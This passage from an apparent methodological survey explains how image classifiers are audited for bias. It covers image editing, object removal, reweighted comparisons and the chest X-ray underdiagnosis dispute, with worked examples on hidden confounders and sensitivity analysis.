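The portraits and the grids also differ in ways other than their correlations. The grid faces are synthetic, and the classifiers made at least as many errors on them as on the portraits. The researchers did not test the three commercial systems on the grids, so the finding on skin tone holds at most for the two classifiers they trained.

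Even for those two, changing the image has a weak point, which Balakrishnan and colleagues found after collecting the labels. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman, it tended to add earrings. A classifier that associates earrings with women would then do unusually well on dark-skinned women. Annotators had not labelled earrings, so the regression couldn't account for them. If dark skin did cause more errors on women, the earrings could have hidden part of the effect.

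The coefficient for gender needs a different caution because it describes errors, not outputs. Darkening the skin of a face doesn't change the correct answer, so any change in error comes from a change in output. Changing a face from male to female, however, changes the correct answer. The coefficient therefore means that the classifiers are wrong more often about women, which depends on the threshold that separates the two answers. The excess errors on women appeared at the usual threshold of 0.5, whereas a threshold of 0.8 gave the fewest errors overall.

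Balakrishnan and colleagues also claim that experimental measurements hold for any population because they are a property of the algorithm. This is true of the output for a single face, but an average depends on which faces go into it. Their data show age and gender acting jointly, and one classifier often misclassified very young boys as girls, so a gender gap measured on adults may not hold for children.

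### Editing a photograph step by step

Newer methods start from a real photograph and change it on instruction. Penzel and Denzler begin with an attribute and a sentence such as "change the fur color to black". Their editor is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step the model predicts the noise both with and without the instruction, and combines the two predictions:

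ē = e(without) + s · (e(with) − e(without))

The number s controls the strength of the edit. At s = 1 the result is the prediction with the instruction, and larger values exaggerate the difference the instruction makes. Raising s from about 1 to 15 in small steps produces a series of pictures in which a light-furred dog gradually turns black. A second number controls how closely the result must resemble the original photograph.

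The researchers run the classifier on every picture in the series and average the absolute change in output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. With two pictures, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs. A longer series can reveal effects that rise and fall. For instance, an age classifier's output might rise as brown hair turns grey and then fall as it turns white, since some young people bleach their hair.

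To rule out noise, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the score for the true order is unusual. This test shows that the output changes in an orderly way as the edit gets stronger, but not which change in the picture was responsible.

They first tried the method on three cat-dog classifiers, two of which had a built-in bias. One biased network was trained only on dark cats and light dogs, the other only on light cats and dark dogs, and the third network on ordinary photographs. When the editor darkened the fur of a light-furred dog, both biased networks changed their answer and the third did not. The biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110, but the unbiased one scored almost as high, at 0.0099, because its output also moved towards "cat" without crossing the threshold. The gap was wider when the researchers lightened the fur of all the dark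 cats in the test set, with scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. Given their training data, the biased networks should rely more on fur colour, but we don't know how large the effect should be, so the experiment can confirm the ranking of the scores but not their size.

Penzel and Denzler also used their score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. The predictions were right 84% and 82% of the time for the two biased networks, while methods that highlight influential regions of a picture reached 68% at best. However, the score is calculated from the network's outputs on the same edited pictures, which gives it an advantage over those methods. It would also have predicted just as well if the editor had reshaped the dog's ears while darkening its fur.

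Their experiment on skin cancer avoids this problem because it needs no generator. In a public archive of skin photographs, coloured patches stuck to the skin appear alongside harmless moles, and a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless. The researchers cut patches out of some photographs and blended them at increasing opacity into pictures of melanomas. They used ten melanomas that the networks had classified correctly, with five patches for each.

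| Network | Score after training without patches | Score after training with patches on half the harmless moles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

After the researchers pasted patches into the pictures, the ResNet18 trained with patches changed its average prediction from melanoma to harmless. This is strong evidence that the patch caused the change, because the researchers knew which pixels they had altered. Predictions from the networks trained without patches barely changed on the same altered pictures, so the pasting itself probably wasn't the cause.

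In another experiment they changed the scene instead of editing the image. They photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as each turned on a turntable. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, gave the correct caption its highest scores when the toy was sideways to the camera and its lowest when it faced towards or away from it. This method leaves no editing traces, but it is of little use for testing how a model's predictions would change if a person in an existing photograph were older.

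### Taking objects out of a picture

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, remove things from a picture and see how much the classifier's confidence falls. A language model that accepts images lists what it finds in the picture, such as eye, beak, feathers and macaw. A second model marks the pixels that belong to each item, and a third fills the marked area with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. If ŷ is the classifier's original answer and x̃ₖ is the picture without item k, the contribution of k is

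f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃ₖ)

The auditor needs only the classifier's outputs and doesn't have to decide beforehand which items to study.

Russo and colleagues tested three classifiers on 15,380 images. Removing an item lowered the classifier's confidence by 47% to 52% on average, depending on the classifier, and removing the most influential item in each image lowered it by 94% to 96%. With CE-FAM, an earlier method that locates items using the network's internal activity, the drops were 44% to 49% and 84% to 88%.

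Large drops are expected when the item removed is the thing the classifier recognised. The test excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of an image, so once "macaw" is on the list, the method can delete the whole bird. Size also complicates comparisons between items, because a parrot takes up far more of the picture than its eye does. The system's summary for the macaw class reports very large drops for "parrot" and "plumage" and small ones for "beak" and "eye", and suggests, without allowing for this difference in size, that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the shape of the beak or eye.

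Russo and colleagues corrected for size in a later test on CLIP and similar models. They ranked the items by influence for each model and removed the top three from the images. Accuracy fell from 69% to 7% for one version of CLIP and from 78% to 14% for SigLIP, a related model. Deleting random areas of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from losing those particular items.

Removal works best for separate objects such as eyeglasses. Skin tone and age can't be taken out of a face, because every face has some skin tone and some age. For example, the method found that "youth" was important to SigLIP for recognising volleyball, but there seems to be no way to cut youth out of a picture without cutting out the young person.

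### What else changes in an edit

The main objection to editing is that a change meant for one attribute affects others. If the model responds to those, the auditor will credit the wrong attribute. Suppose a model ignores glasses, but its output falls by 0.2 when makeup is removed. If the editing tool removes makeup from 15% of faces when it adds glasses, the estimated effect of glasses is −0.03. Editing more photographs will make that estimate more precise but won't remove the error.

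The grids had this fault with beards as well as earrings. The generator often gave men beards when it lengthened their hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this is probably why the classifiers made no more errors on men with longer hair, since a beard makes a man easier to recognise as male.

Diffusion models also tend to change more than the intended attribute. The 2025 preprint of *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* shows two attempts to change only the background behind an animal. In one, the background barely changed but the animal did, and in the other, the diffusion model produced a different animal. Penzel and Denzler switched to simple image processing that brightens or darkens pixels near the edges, but even this seems to have affected some of the animals. They conclude that a person still has to check the edits.

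Such faults may also be more common for some groups than for others. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that between 62% and 71% of edited portraits came out with lighter skin. The share was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for those of White people. If an auditor used such an editor to test whether glasses affect a model's predictions more for Black people than for White people, the result would partly reflect the change in skin tone.

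Many of these side effects come from the editor's training images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor that removed makeup when making a face male but kept long hair, because its training photographs included men with long hair. When a requested edit went against the correlations in those photographs, the editor kept the original features. Image editing can therefore also suffer from thin overlap, since an editor trained on celebrity photographs has almost no examples of makeup on men to learn from.

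More training pictures of the same kind may not fix this. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) examines what labelled pictures can show about how a picture would have looked if one feature had been different. In some cases they only narrow the answer to a range. In one example, they show only that the probability that a second feature would also have changed is at least 0.25. An editor that reproduces its training pictures perfectly can therefore still be wrong about what should change and what should stay the same.

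### Labelling the edited images

Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that the editor needn't be perfect if people label the images it produces. Annotators had labelled facial hair in the grids, so the regression could separate the effect of beards from that of hair length. Once someone notices the earrings, annotators can label those too, and the researchers can adjust for them or correct the generator's directions.

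Another approach is to discard failed edits. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion editor to change features associated with sex, such as the jawline and facial hair, in real photographs. Five annotators judged each pair of original and edited images, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three annotators approved. They kept 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from a second set of faces. A separate group of annotators found that the edits had changed the person's apparent sex in 97% of the pairs kept from CelebA and 99% of those kept from the second set. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96% and 94% of these pairs, respectively.

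The second group didn't check makeup. The editor tended to remove makeup from women, and Jung and colleagues told the first group to allow makeup to change, since otherwise they would have lost many pairs for that reason alone. The effect they measure is therefore partly an effect of makeup. The filter also changes the population under study, as matching does. It keeps fewer than a third of the CelebA faces, the ones that the editor handles well.

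Annotators can only label what they can see. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed images with visible flaws, but they note that even subtle flaws can change a classifier's output. Automatic checks can also miss subtle flaws. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some edits change no nameable feature but still change the outputs of several networks at once, including the networks researchers use to judge the quality of edits.

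Russo and colleagues answer this worry with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of the features that a separate network extracts from them. The distance between the original and edited images was 0.76 on one dataset and 1.20 on another. They call this shift negligible and conclude that the drops in confidence reflect real causal effects. But the distance was this small even though some of the edits deleted the main object in the picture, so it could easily stay small when the inpainting model leaves a faint trace. A small distance between two large sets is also weak evidence about any single image.

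The comparison is more reliable if both versions of an image have been through the same process. All the faces in a grid come from the generator, so flaws they share largely cancel when the auditor takes the difference between the classifier's outputs. In OCCAM and in the pairs made by Jung and colleagues, one picture is an untouched photograph and the other is edited, so every trace of editing counts towards the measured effect. An auditor can estimate how much this matters by making an edit that should not affect the classifier and measuring how much the output changes.

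### Which assumptions editing replaces

Editing the image means an auditor doesn't have to assume that photographs with and without glasses are alike in every unlabelled feature that matters, or rely on overlap in the test set. It also specifies which glasses the auditor means, because the editor draws a particular pair. The result holds for that pair but may not hold for others.

Editing an image requires the auditor to assume that the two versions differ in nothing else the model responds to, apart from changes the auditor counts as part of the attribute, and that the model treats edited pictures as it would real photographs. The first assumption is easier to check than the corresponding one in balancing, because subtracting one version from the other shows every pixel that changed. If the backdrop changed along with the glasses, the auditor can paste the old backdrop back in and run the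 model again. Balancing compares photographs of different people, in which almost every pixel differs and there is no original version to restore.

The second assumption is harder to check when the combination of attributes is unusual, and such combinations are often the reason for editing. If a test set has no photographs of men with makeup, it can't be used to check whether the model behaves the same way on real photographs of them as on edited ones.

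Adjusting for labels on the edited images also brings back some of the assumptions that editing was meant to avoid. Balakrishnan and colleagues say their regression gives causal effects only if the relationship is roughly linear and the regression includes every relevant attribute but leaves out anything that the attribute under study influences. A regression on ordinary photographs must meet the same conditions. The grids make them easier to meet, because hair length is much less tied to gender and skin tone there than in the three sets of real photographs the researchers examined, though beards and makeup remained as unevenly split between men and women as one would expect.

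Even when edits are reliable, measuring how differently a classifier will treat men and women in use requires ordinary photographs. Jung and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair, and it gave different answers for the two versions of a face in 10.3% of their edited CelebA pairs. They trained a second classifier with a penalty for such differences, and the figure fell to 2.5%. On ordinary photographs, however, the second classifier treated men and women less alike than the first. Among people with the same true hair colour, the largest gap between the sexes in how often it gave a particular answer was 51 percentage points, compared with 47 for the first. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which are correlated with sex in the photographs but stay the same in the edits.

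## The case for reading balanced comparisons as descriptions

The gap of 51 percentage points that Jung and colleagues found between men and women describes how their classifier treats the people in those photographs, whether it responds to sex, to hair length or to something nobody has labelled. On a third view, an auditor should read an adjusted difference the same way. It is the gap in mean output between people with and without glasses in a collection of photographs where both groups have the same mix of ages, and it does not show what causes that gap.

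### The population behind a weighted mean

Let Q(z) be any mix of the other labels, such as the test set's 60% young and 40% old, or half and half. Imagine a collection of images that all have attribute value a. Their other labels have the mix Q, and within each combination of labels the images are distributed as in the test set, which P(x | a, z) denotes. The mean output over this collection is

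∫ f(x) · [Σ_z Q(z) · P(x | a, z)] dx = Σ_z Q(z) · E[f(X) | A=a, Z=z]

The bracket on the left is the distribution of images in the imagined collection. Moving the sum outside the integral gives the right side, because the integral of f(x) · P(x | a, z) is the mean output for images with labels a and z. If Q is the mix in the whole test set, the right side is the weighted mean from the glasses example. For any other mix, the auditor makes the weights proportional to Q(z) / P(z | a).

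The equality still needs no causal assumption, and overlap only for the combinations in Q. An auditor can therefore exclude from Q any combinations missing from the test set, such as men with makeup, and state which people the comparison covers.

In the bookshelf example, the adjusted difference was 0.06 even though the model ignored glasses. That figure is wrong as an estimate of what glasses do, but it is correct as a description, because people with glasses in such a collection pose in front of bookshelves more often and get outputs 0.06 higher on average. Reweighting changes only how much each photograph counts, so it is not equivalent to taking off someone's glasses, which changes what a photograph shows.

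To predict the gap in a new population, the auditor needs its mix of labels and must further assume that P(x | a, z), or at least the mean output within each combination of labels, is the same there. Suppose a passport office plans to use the model on photographs with plain backdrops. If the auditor reweighted the test set to match the ages of passport applicants exactly, the predicted gap would still be 0.06, when the real one is 0. This assumption is easier to check than the absence of unmeasured confounding, because the auditor can label a few hundred passport photographs, run the model on them and compare the means within each age group.

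### Why the best possible model can do worse on one group

Many audits compare a model's errors between groups of people. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out when gaps in error reflect differences between the groups, and when balancing removes those gaps, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. In their notation, X is what the model receives, R is its score, A is the group, and Y is the correct label (Y was the model's output in the earlier discussion of potential outputs). They assume the goal is accurate prediction for every group and warn that this goal needs its own justification.

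They start from the Bayes-optimal model, which returns the true probability of a positive label given its inputs. No model with the same inputs can predict better, yet its performance usually differs between groups. In one of their simulations, the input X is a single number, centred on −2 in one group and on 0 in the other, and in both groups the probability of a positive label is 1 / (1 + e^(−x/2)). At the centre of the first group this probability is 27%, so the best guess is "negative", which is wrong 27% of the time. At the centre of the second group it is 50%, so any guess is wrong half the time. The optimal model therefore makes more errors on the second group, even though it treats equal inputs the same way, and more training data would not help.

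Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift and describe three other simple patterns. In the first two rows of the table, the inputs influence the label, as when smoking raises the risk of a disease. In the last two rows, the label influences the inputs, as when a disease leaves a shadow on an X-ray. The last column applies to models that do not receive the group as an input.

| Pattern | Same in every group | Differs between groups | Balancing that removes the gap |
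|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | On X |
| Outcome shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | Neither X nor Y is enough |
| Label shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) | On Y |
| Presentation shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Neither X nor Y is enough |

Optimal prediction doesn't guarantee equal performance in any of the four. If a model receives group membership as an input and gives the right probabilities for each group, balancing on the score R removes the gap, because a score of 0.3 then means a 30% risk in every group.

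### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

To check a group a, Pfohl and colleagues pick a variable V to balance and a performance measure m(R, Y), such as whether the prediction is wrong. They weight everyone in the whole population in proportion to P(A=a | V). This turns the population's distribution of V, P(V), into that of the group, P(V | A=a). If M_a is the weighted mean of m, then

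T_a = E[m(R, Y) | A=a] − M_a

is the gap between the group and a population with the group's own mix of V. The same arithmetic works for outputs. In the glasses example, a quarter of the people with glasses are young and three quarters are old. Reweighting all 1,000 people to that mix gives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.50, the same as the unweighted mean for people with glasses, so T_a is 0.

These weights lie between 0 and 1, so a rare combination can't receive an enormous weight as it can with inverse weights. The drawback is that the reweighted population includes the group itself, so T_a multiplies the difference between the group and everyone else at each value of V by everyone else's share of the people with that value. If a group makes up 80% of the population at every value of V, T_a is a fifth of the difference between that group and the rest. A small T_a for a majority group is therefore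 weak evidence that the group fares like the others.

T_a can also be used to test conditional independence. If scores and labels are unrelated to the group among people with the same V ({R, Y} ⟂ A | V), then T_a must be 0. A value clearly different from 0 therefore refutes that independence, but a value of 0 doesn't prove it, since differences at two values of V can cancel. When V is the model's complete input X and the model doesn't receive the group, R is fixed once X is known. T_a then tests only whether knowing the group would help predict the correct label for people with the same inputs, not how the model's output would change if someone belonged to another group.

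### Simulated data and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on seven artificial settings: the four simple patterns, two combinations of them, and one in which X almost reveals the group. For each setting, they generated 70,000 records, trained decision-tree models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. They trained one model on X alone, another on X and the group, and a separate model for each group.

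For models that received only X, balancing on X removed the gap in log loss (a penalty that grows when a model is confident and wrong) only under covariate shift and when X almost revealed the group. Balancing on Y removed the gap only under label shift, where 50% of one group and 10% of the other had positive labels. Knowing the group improved predictions in every setting except the two where balancing on X worked. These results match the theory, though simulations with one input and two groups are far simpler than a set of photographs.

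When X reveals the group, hardly any two people have the same X but belong to different groups, so balancing on X accounts for every gap, whatever produced it. This matters for images because a photograph of a face usually reveals perceived gender. An auditor who somehow balanced men and women on the entire image would therefore learn nothing from finding no gap.

The researchers then used census survey records from California for 2013 to 2018. The first task was to predict whether each of 950,197 working adults earned more than $50,000, from inputs such as age, education, occupation and hours worked. The share earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20% of Hispanic people to 50% of White people. The second task was to predict which of 729,432 people with low incomes had public health insurance. The share with public insurance ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

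In the income task, race and ethnicity added little to the predictions, and differences in the inputs accounted for more of the performance gaps. In the insurance task, race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and balancing on the inputs did not generally remove the gaps. Covariate shift is therefore a poor description of the insurance data. Something associated with race or ethnicity, and missing from the inputs, is related to who has public insurance, but the test can't identify what it is.

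Pfohl and colleagues warn that balancing can make a badly fitted model look fine. Under covariate shift, any model that doesn't receive the group as an input passes the test when V is X, even one that guesses at random. Suppose a network never learned to read images from portable X-ray machines, and most of one group's images come from these machines. The network fails equally on everyone's portable images, so balancing on machine type removes the gap between the groups. The group with more portable images still suffers most of the errors, and better training might fix them.

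Choosing V therefore requires causal assumptions, although computing T_a does not. T_a is a correct description for any V, but only some choices of V make it useful. If a disease looks the same in every group but is more common in one, balancing on the disease makes sense. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, the recorded diagnosis is faulty, and balancing on it can hide the problem. Pfohl and colleagues recommend choosing V from knowledge of how the data arose and reporting the ordinary comparison next to the balanced one.

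### The dispute over "no finding"

Researchers have argued over this problem in chest X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public datasets, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, which together hold 707,626 images. They studied the "no finding" label, which means an image shows no disease. A false positive on this label means the network classified a sick patient as healthy, so they used the false-positive rate as the underdiagnosis rate.

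In MIMIC-CXR this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The same groups had lower false-negative rates, meaning that the network called their healthy members sick less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis, since a network that was noisier on these groups would make more errors of both kinds. But in ChestX-ray14, which comes from a hospital that admits only patients with diseases under study there, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates.

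They define bias as a difference in performance between groups, so by that definition their result is a description. The dispute is about their further conclusion that the networks amplify existing bias in medical care.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the groups differ in age and other characteristics, in how common each disease is, and perhaps in how accurately doctors diagnosed them, and that these differences could be involved. For example, 7% to 9% of CheXpert images of women over 40 are labelled "no finding", depending on race. Among women under 40, the share is 15% for White, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used one decision threshold for everyone, which Bernhardt and colleagues argue should be expected to give unequal error rates in such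 data.

Differences in how common disease is can't produce the pattern alone. The false-positive rate covers only patients whose records show disease. If their images looked the same in every group, a network that uses only the image would have the same false-positive rate in each group, as in the label-shift row of the table. But the images also show signs of age. Since healthy X-rays are more common among the young, an accurate network will give a young person's image a higher "no finding" score. With a single threshold, it will call more young people healthy, which raises their false-positive rate and lowers their false-negative rate, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed.

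The critics' other main argument concerns the test labels, which came from a random split of the same data as the training labels. Suppose 100 patients in a group are sick and doctors recorded 20 of them as "no finding". A network that copies the doctors' labels would seem to make no errors, while one that correctly calls all 100 sick would seem to make 20. Those 20 errors would count as false negatives for "no finding", but the under-served groups had fewer false negatives and more false positives, so the example doesn't explain the published gaps. It does show that a test set with such labels can't establish that a network is unbiased.

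Bernhardt and colleagues also see a contradiction in the original study. The gaps show underdiagnosis only if the test labels are accurate, but then the training labels must be accurate too, and the network has no biased diagnoses to learn from. This is a good objection to the explanation that biased training labels caused the gaps, but a network could still do worse on a group for another reason, such as having too few images of that group in its training data. The critics don't claim that the networks are fair.

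A second letter, by Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), made the related argument stated in its title, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Lee (2022) reported in *Diagnosis*, a news item in a pathology magazine, that the original researchers accepted several points, including those about differences in disease frequency and the software that extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be dealt with before anyone uses such systems on patients.

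### Resampling the test patients

The three critics and a colleague then tested their explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They trained a standard image network on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR, and set one threshold for all patients so that the overall false-positive rate was 20%. They resampled each test set with replacement so that White, Asian and Black patients were equally common and had similar ages and disease frequencies. They studied "no finding" and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

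False-positive rates before and after resampling:

| Label and dataset | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

After resampling, the gap in "no finding" between Black and White patients disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from six percentage points to one on MIMIC-CXR. The gap in pleural effusion mostly remained. On CheXpert, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

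Glocker and colleagues conclude that the "no finding" gaps may come mainly from differences between the patients in the test sets, and that the networks are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger on CheXpert than on MIMIC-CXR. After resampling, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which does not rise just because a network gives one answer more often, was 0.54 for Black and 0.57 for White patients on CheXpert, but 0.64 and 0.63 on MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, the network seems to separate patients with and without effusion equally well in both groups, but its scores for Black patients are lower relative to the threshold.

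The resampled results are also less precise than they look. The CheXpert test set has 312 "no finding" scans from Black patients. The 95% interval for the true-positive rate on these scans was 0.80 to 0.88 before resampling and 0.80 to 0.82 afterwards. Resampling repeats scans without adding patients, so the interval presumably narrowed because it was calculated as if the copies were new scans.

Balancing the test set for race, age and disease also created a gap between women and men. On the original CheXpert test set, the network correctly recognised 79% of "no finding" scans for both sexes, but on the resampled set the figures were 78% for women and 82% for men.

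The researchers also tested each network on the other network's dataset. On CheXpert's "no finding" label, the false-positive rate for Black patients was 0.23 whether the network had been trained on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. The reverse swap left the rate on MIMIC-CXR at 0.25. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients. That is plausible, but a bias common to both datasets would also remain after the swap. Such a bias is possible because both datasets come from American hospitals, and software extracted both sets of labels from radiologists' reports.

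The two sides' findings are compatible. Among patients in the original CheXpert test set whose records showed disease, the network wrongly called 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients healthy at the shared threshold. A hospital with similar patients should expect a similar gap, and resampling the test data does not help the patients affected by it. The gap disappears in the resampled test set, where the groups have similar ages and diseases.

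### Chest X-ray studies since 2025

Some recent studies still infer a cause directly from a performance gap. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared performance by age and sex and treated significant differences as a sign that models inherit demographic biases from their training data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found gaps of around 20% in the "no finding" false-positive rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. False-positive and false-negative rates again moved in opposite directions, as expected if scores shift relative to a shared threshold.

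Others adopted balancing, sometimes with too much confidence. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) resampled its test set to equalise the demographic groups and keep disease frequency comparable, then attributed the remaining gaps to the model's behaviour. Its measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a disease scores higher than one without it. Disease frequency alone doesn't change this probability, so equalising it rules out few other explanations for the gaps. The groups could still differ in how severe their disease is or how accurate their labels are.

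*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that 18.3% of Black patients in its data had cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), compared with 11.5% of White and 12.9% of Asian patients. It warns that such differences could confound comparisons. It also found that radiologists disagreed at similar rates across groups, except for a larger difference by age, and infers that label noise is probably not a major source of the gaps. However, disagreement rates can't reveal errors that radiologists share, such as systematic underdiagnosis.

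The choice of balancing method can matter as much as the decision to balance. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) compares a network's performance on an ordinary test set, a reweighted one and a matched one. For cardiomegaly, the AUROC was 0.81 on the ordinary set, 0.75 after reweighting and 0.67 after matching. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, it was 0.89, 0.86 and 0.75. None of these figures is the network's true performance. If patients with and without a disease are hard to tell apart in the matched set, the low figures describe how the network does on hard comparisons, which may be what a doctor wants to know.

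*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) addresses composition more directly by comparing groups within one hospital, one type of X-ray view and one age band, across several networks. According to its full title, the differences are at the shared decision threshold.

### What a description can say about repairs

Critics of the descriptive reading can fairly object that people commission audits to fix problems. If the network detects fewer effusions in Black patients, a hospital could lower the threshold, relabel the images, collect more of them or retrain the network. The right repair depends on the cause, which an adjusted difference doesn't identify. An auditor who calls the result a description may only be avoiding the question that matters to the hospital.

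A description can still show where to look and rule out some explanations. The effusion gap on CheXpert remained when the groups had similar ages and disease frequencies, so recorded differences in age and disease frequency don't account for it. The "no finding" gap did disappear, so a hospital has less reason to start by retraining the network for that label and could look at the threshold first. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* describes work by Lotter, who reduced an underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by choosing separate thresholds for different X-ray views. An auditor can measure whether such a change narrows the gap without first settling why the gap arose.

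Labels can also be too coarse to separate subgroups with very different disease frequencies. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a cardiomegaly network on 22,281 X-rays. The share of images showing the condition ranged from 10% to 24% across groups defined by recorded information such as age, but from 8% to 61% across the subgroups that the study's own method found. An auditor who balanced only the recorded groups could leave these larger differences in place.

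Finding out whether a network uses race takes a different kind of study. One common approach is to freeze a disease network and train a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* finds demographic information in many disease networks this way and links it to gaps in fairness. But Glocker and colleagues predicted race nearly as accurately with a network trained only on everyday photographs. Features can therefore help predict race even if nothing in the network's training connected race with disease. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures whether fairness gaps grow as a network encodes a sensitive attribute more strongly. This requires training several versions of the network, which an auditor with only the finished model can't do.

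With the test set alone, the auditor can add labels for disease severity, X-ray view or type of machine and see whether the effusion gap shrinks. If it doesn't, the remaining possible explanations include unlabelled features and incorrect original diagnoses.

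## Image features without labels, and labels with errors

The two remaining explanations for the effusion gap, unlabelled features and incorrect labels, can affect any comparison that balances on labels. In the bookshelf example, an unlabelled feature produced an adjusted difference for a model that ignored glasses. Such a feature can also make that model look the same as one that responds to glasses.

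### Two models with the same averages

Suppose that some of the 1,000 portraits of young and old people show a studio backdrop, which nobody has labelled. At each age, the backdrop appears in 70% of the images with glasses and 30% of those without. Putting glasses on someone would not change the backdrop. Two models score how likely each person is to be a professor:

Model 1: 0.32 + 0.16 × glasses

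Model 2: 0.2 + 0.4 × backdrop

"Glasses" and "backdrop" are 1 if the image shows them and 0 if it doesn't. Model 1 returns 0.48 for everyone with glasses and 0.32 for everyone without. Model 2 doesn't use glasses, but its mean output is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.48 for people with glasses and 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.32 for people without. These means are the same at both ages, so balancing on age doesn't change them. The adjusted difference is 0.16 for both models, although glasses have an effect of 0.16 on Model 1 and none on Model 2.

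An auditor who looks at individual scores could tell Models 1 and 2 apart, because Model 1 returns only 0.32 and 0.48, while Model 2 returns only 0.2 and 0.6. But this works only because the models are so simple. A third model could respond to both glasses and blur, where blur varies evenly from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to age or glasses. It returns 0.6 if blur is below 0.7 in an image with glasses, or below 0.3 in an image without them, and 0.2 otherwise. Glasses raise this model's mean output by 0.16, yet 70% of images with glasses and 30% of those without get a score of 0.6, exactly as with Model 2. The auditor cannot distinguish Model 2 from the third model using the scores and the labels for age and glasses, however large the test set.

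The auditor can balance on the backdrop only if someone thinks of it and annotators label it. If the auditor then balances on both backdrop and age, the adjusted difference falls to 0 for Model 2 and stays at 0.16 for Model 1.

### How strong a hidden feature would have to be

A defender of balancing can reply that few hidden features are strong enough to produce a difference of 0.16. Sensitivity analysis makes this argument precise by calculating how much bias a hidden feature of a given strength would cause. Let U be 1 if the image has the hidden feature and 0 if not, and suppose that the mean output for each combination is

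E[f(X) | A, Z, U] = α(Z) + τA + γU

where τ is the effect of glasses and γ the effect of the hidden feature. Subtracting the mean for A=0 from the mean for A=1 within each combination of labels, and averaging over the mix in the test set, gives

adjusted difference = τ + γδ

where δ is the difference in how often the hidden feature occurs with and without glasses, averaged in the same way. The bias is γδ. For Model 2 it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is the whole adjusted difference.

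The formula assumes additivity, meaning that the hidden feature changes the output by the same amount at every age, with or without glasses. It also assumes that glasses don't affect the hidden feature and that no other confounder remains.

Under these assumptions, if no hidden feature changes the output by more than 0.2 or differs in frequency by more than 30 percentage points, the bias is at most 0.06 in either direction, so the effect of glasses lies between 0.10 and 0.22. Anyone who doubts these limits can substitute others. Since γ and δ can't exceed 1, a feature that explains the whole 0.16 must change the output by at least 0.16 and differ in frequency by at least 16 points. The auditor can also check a specific feature, such as the backdrop, by labelling it in a few hundred images to estimate δ and swapping it in some photographs to estimate γ.

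But showing that each hidden feature is weak isn't enough, because eight features that each change the output by 0.1 and differ in frequency by 20 points would together produce the same 0.16.

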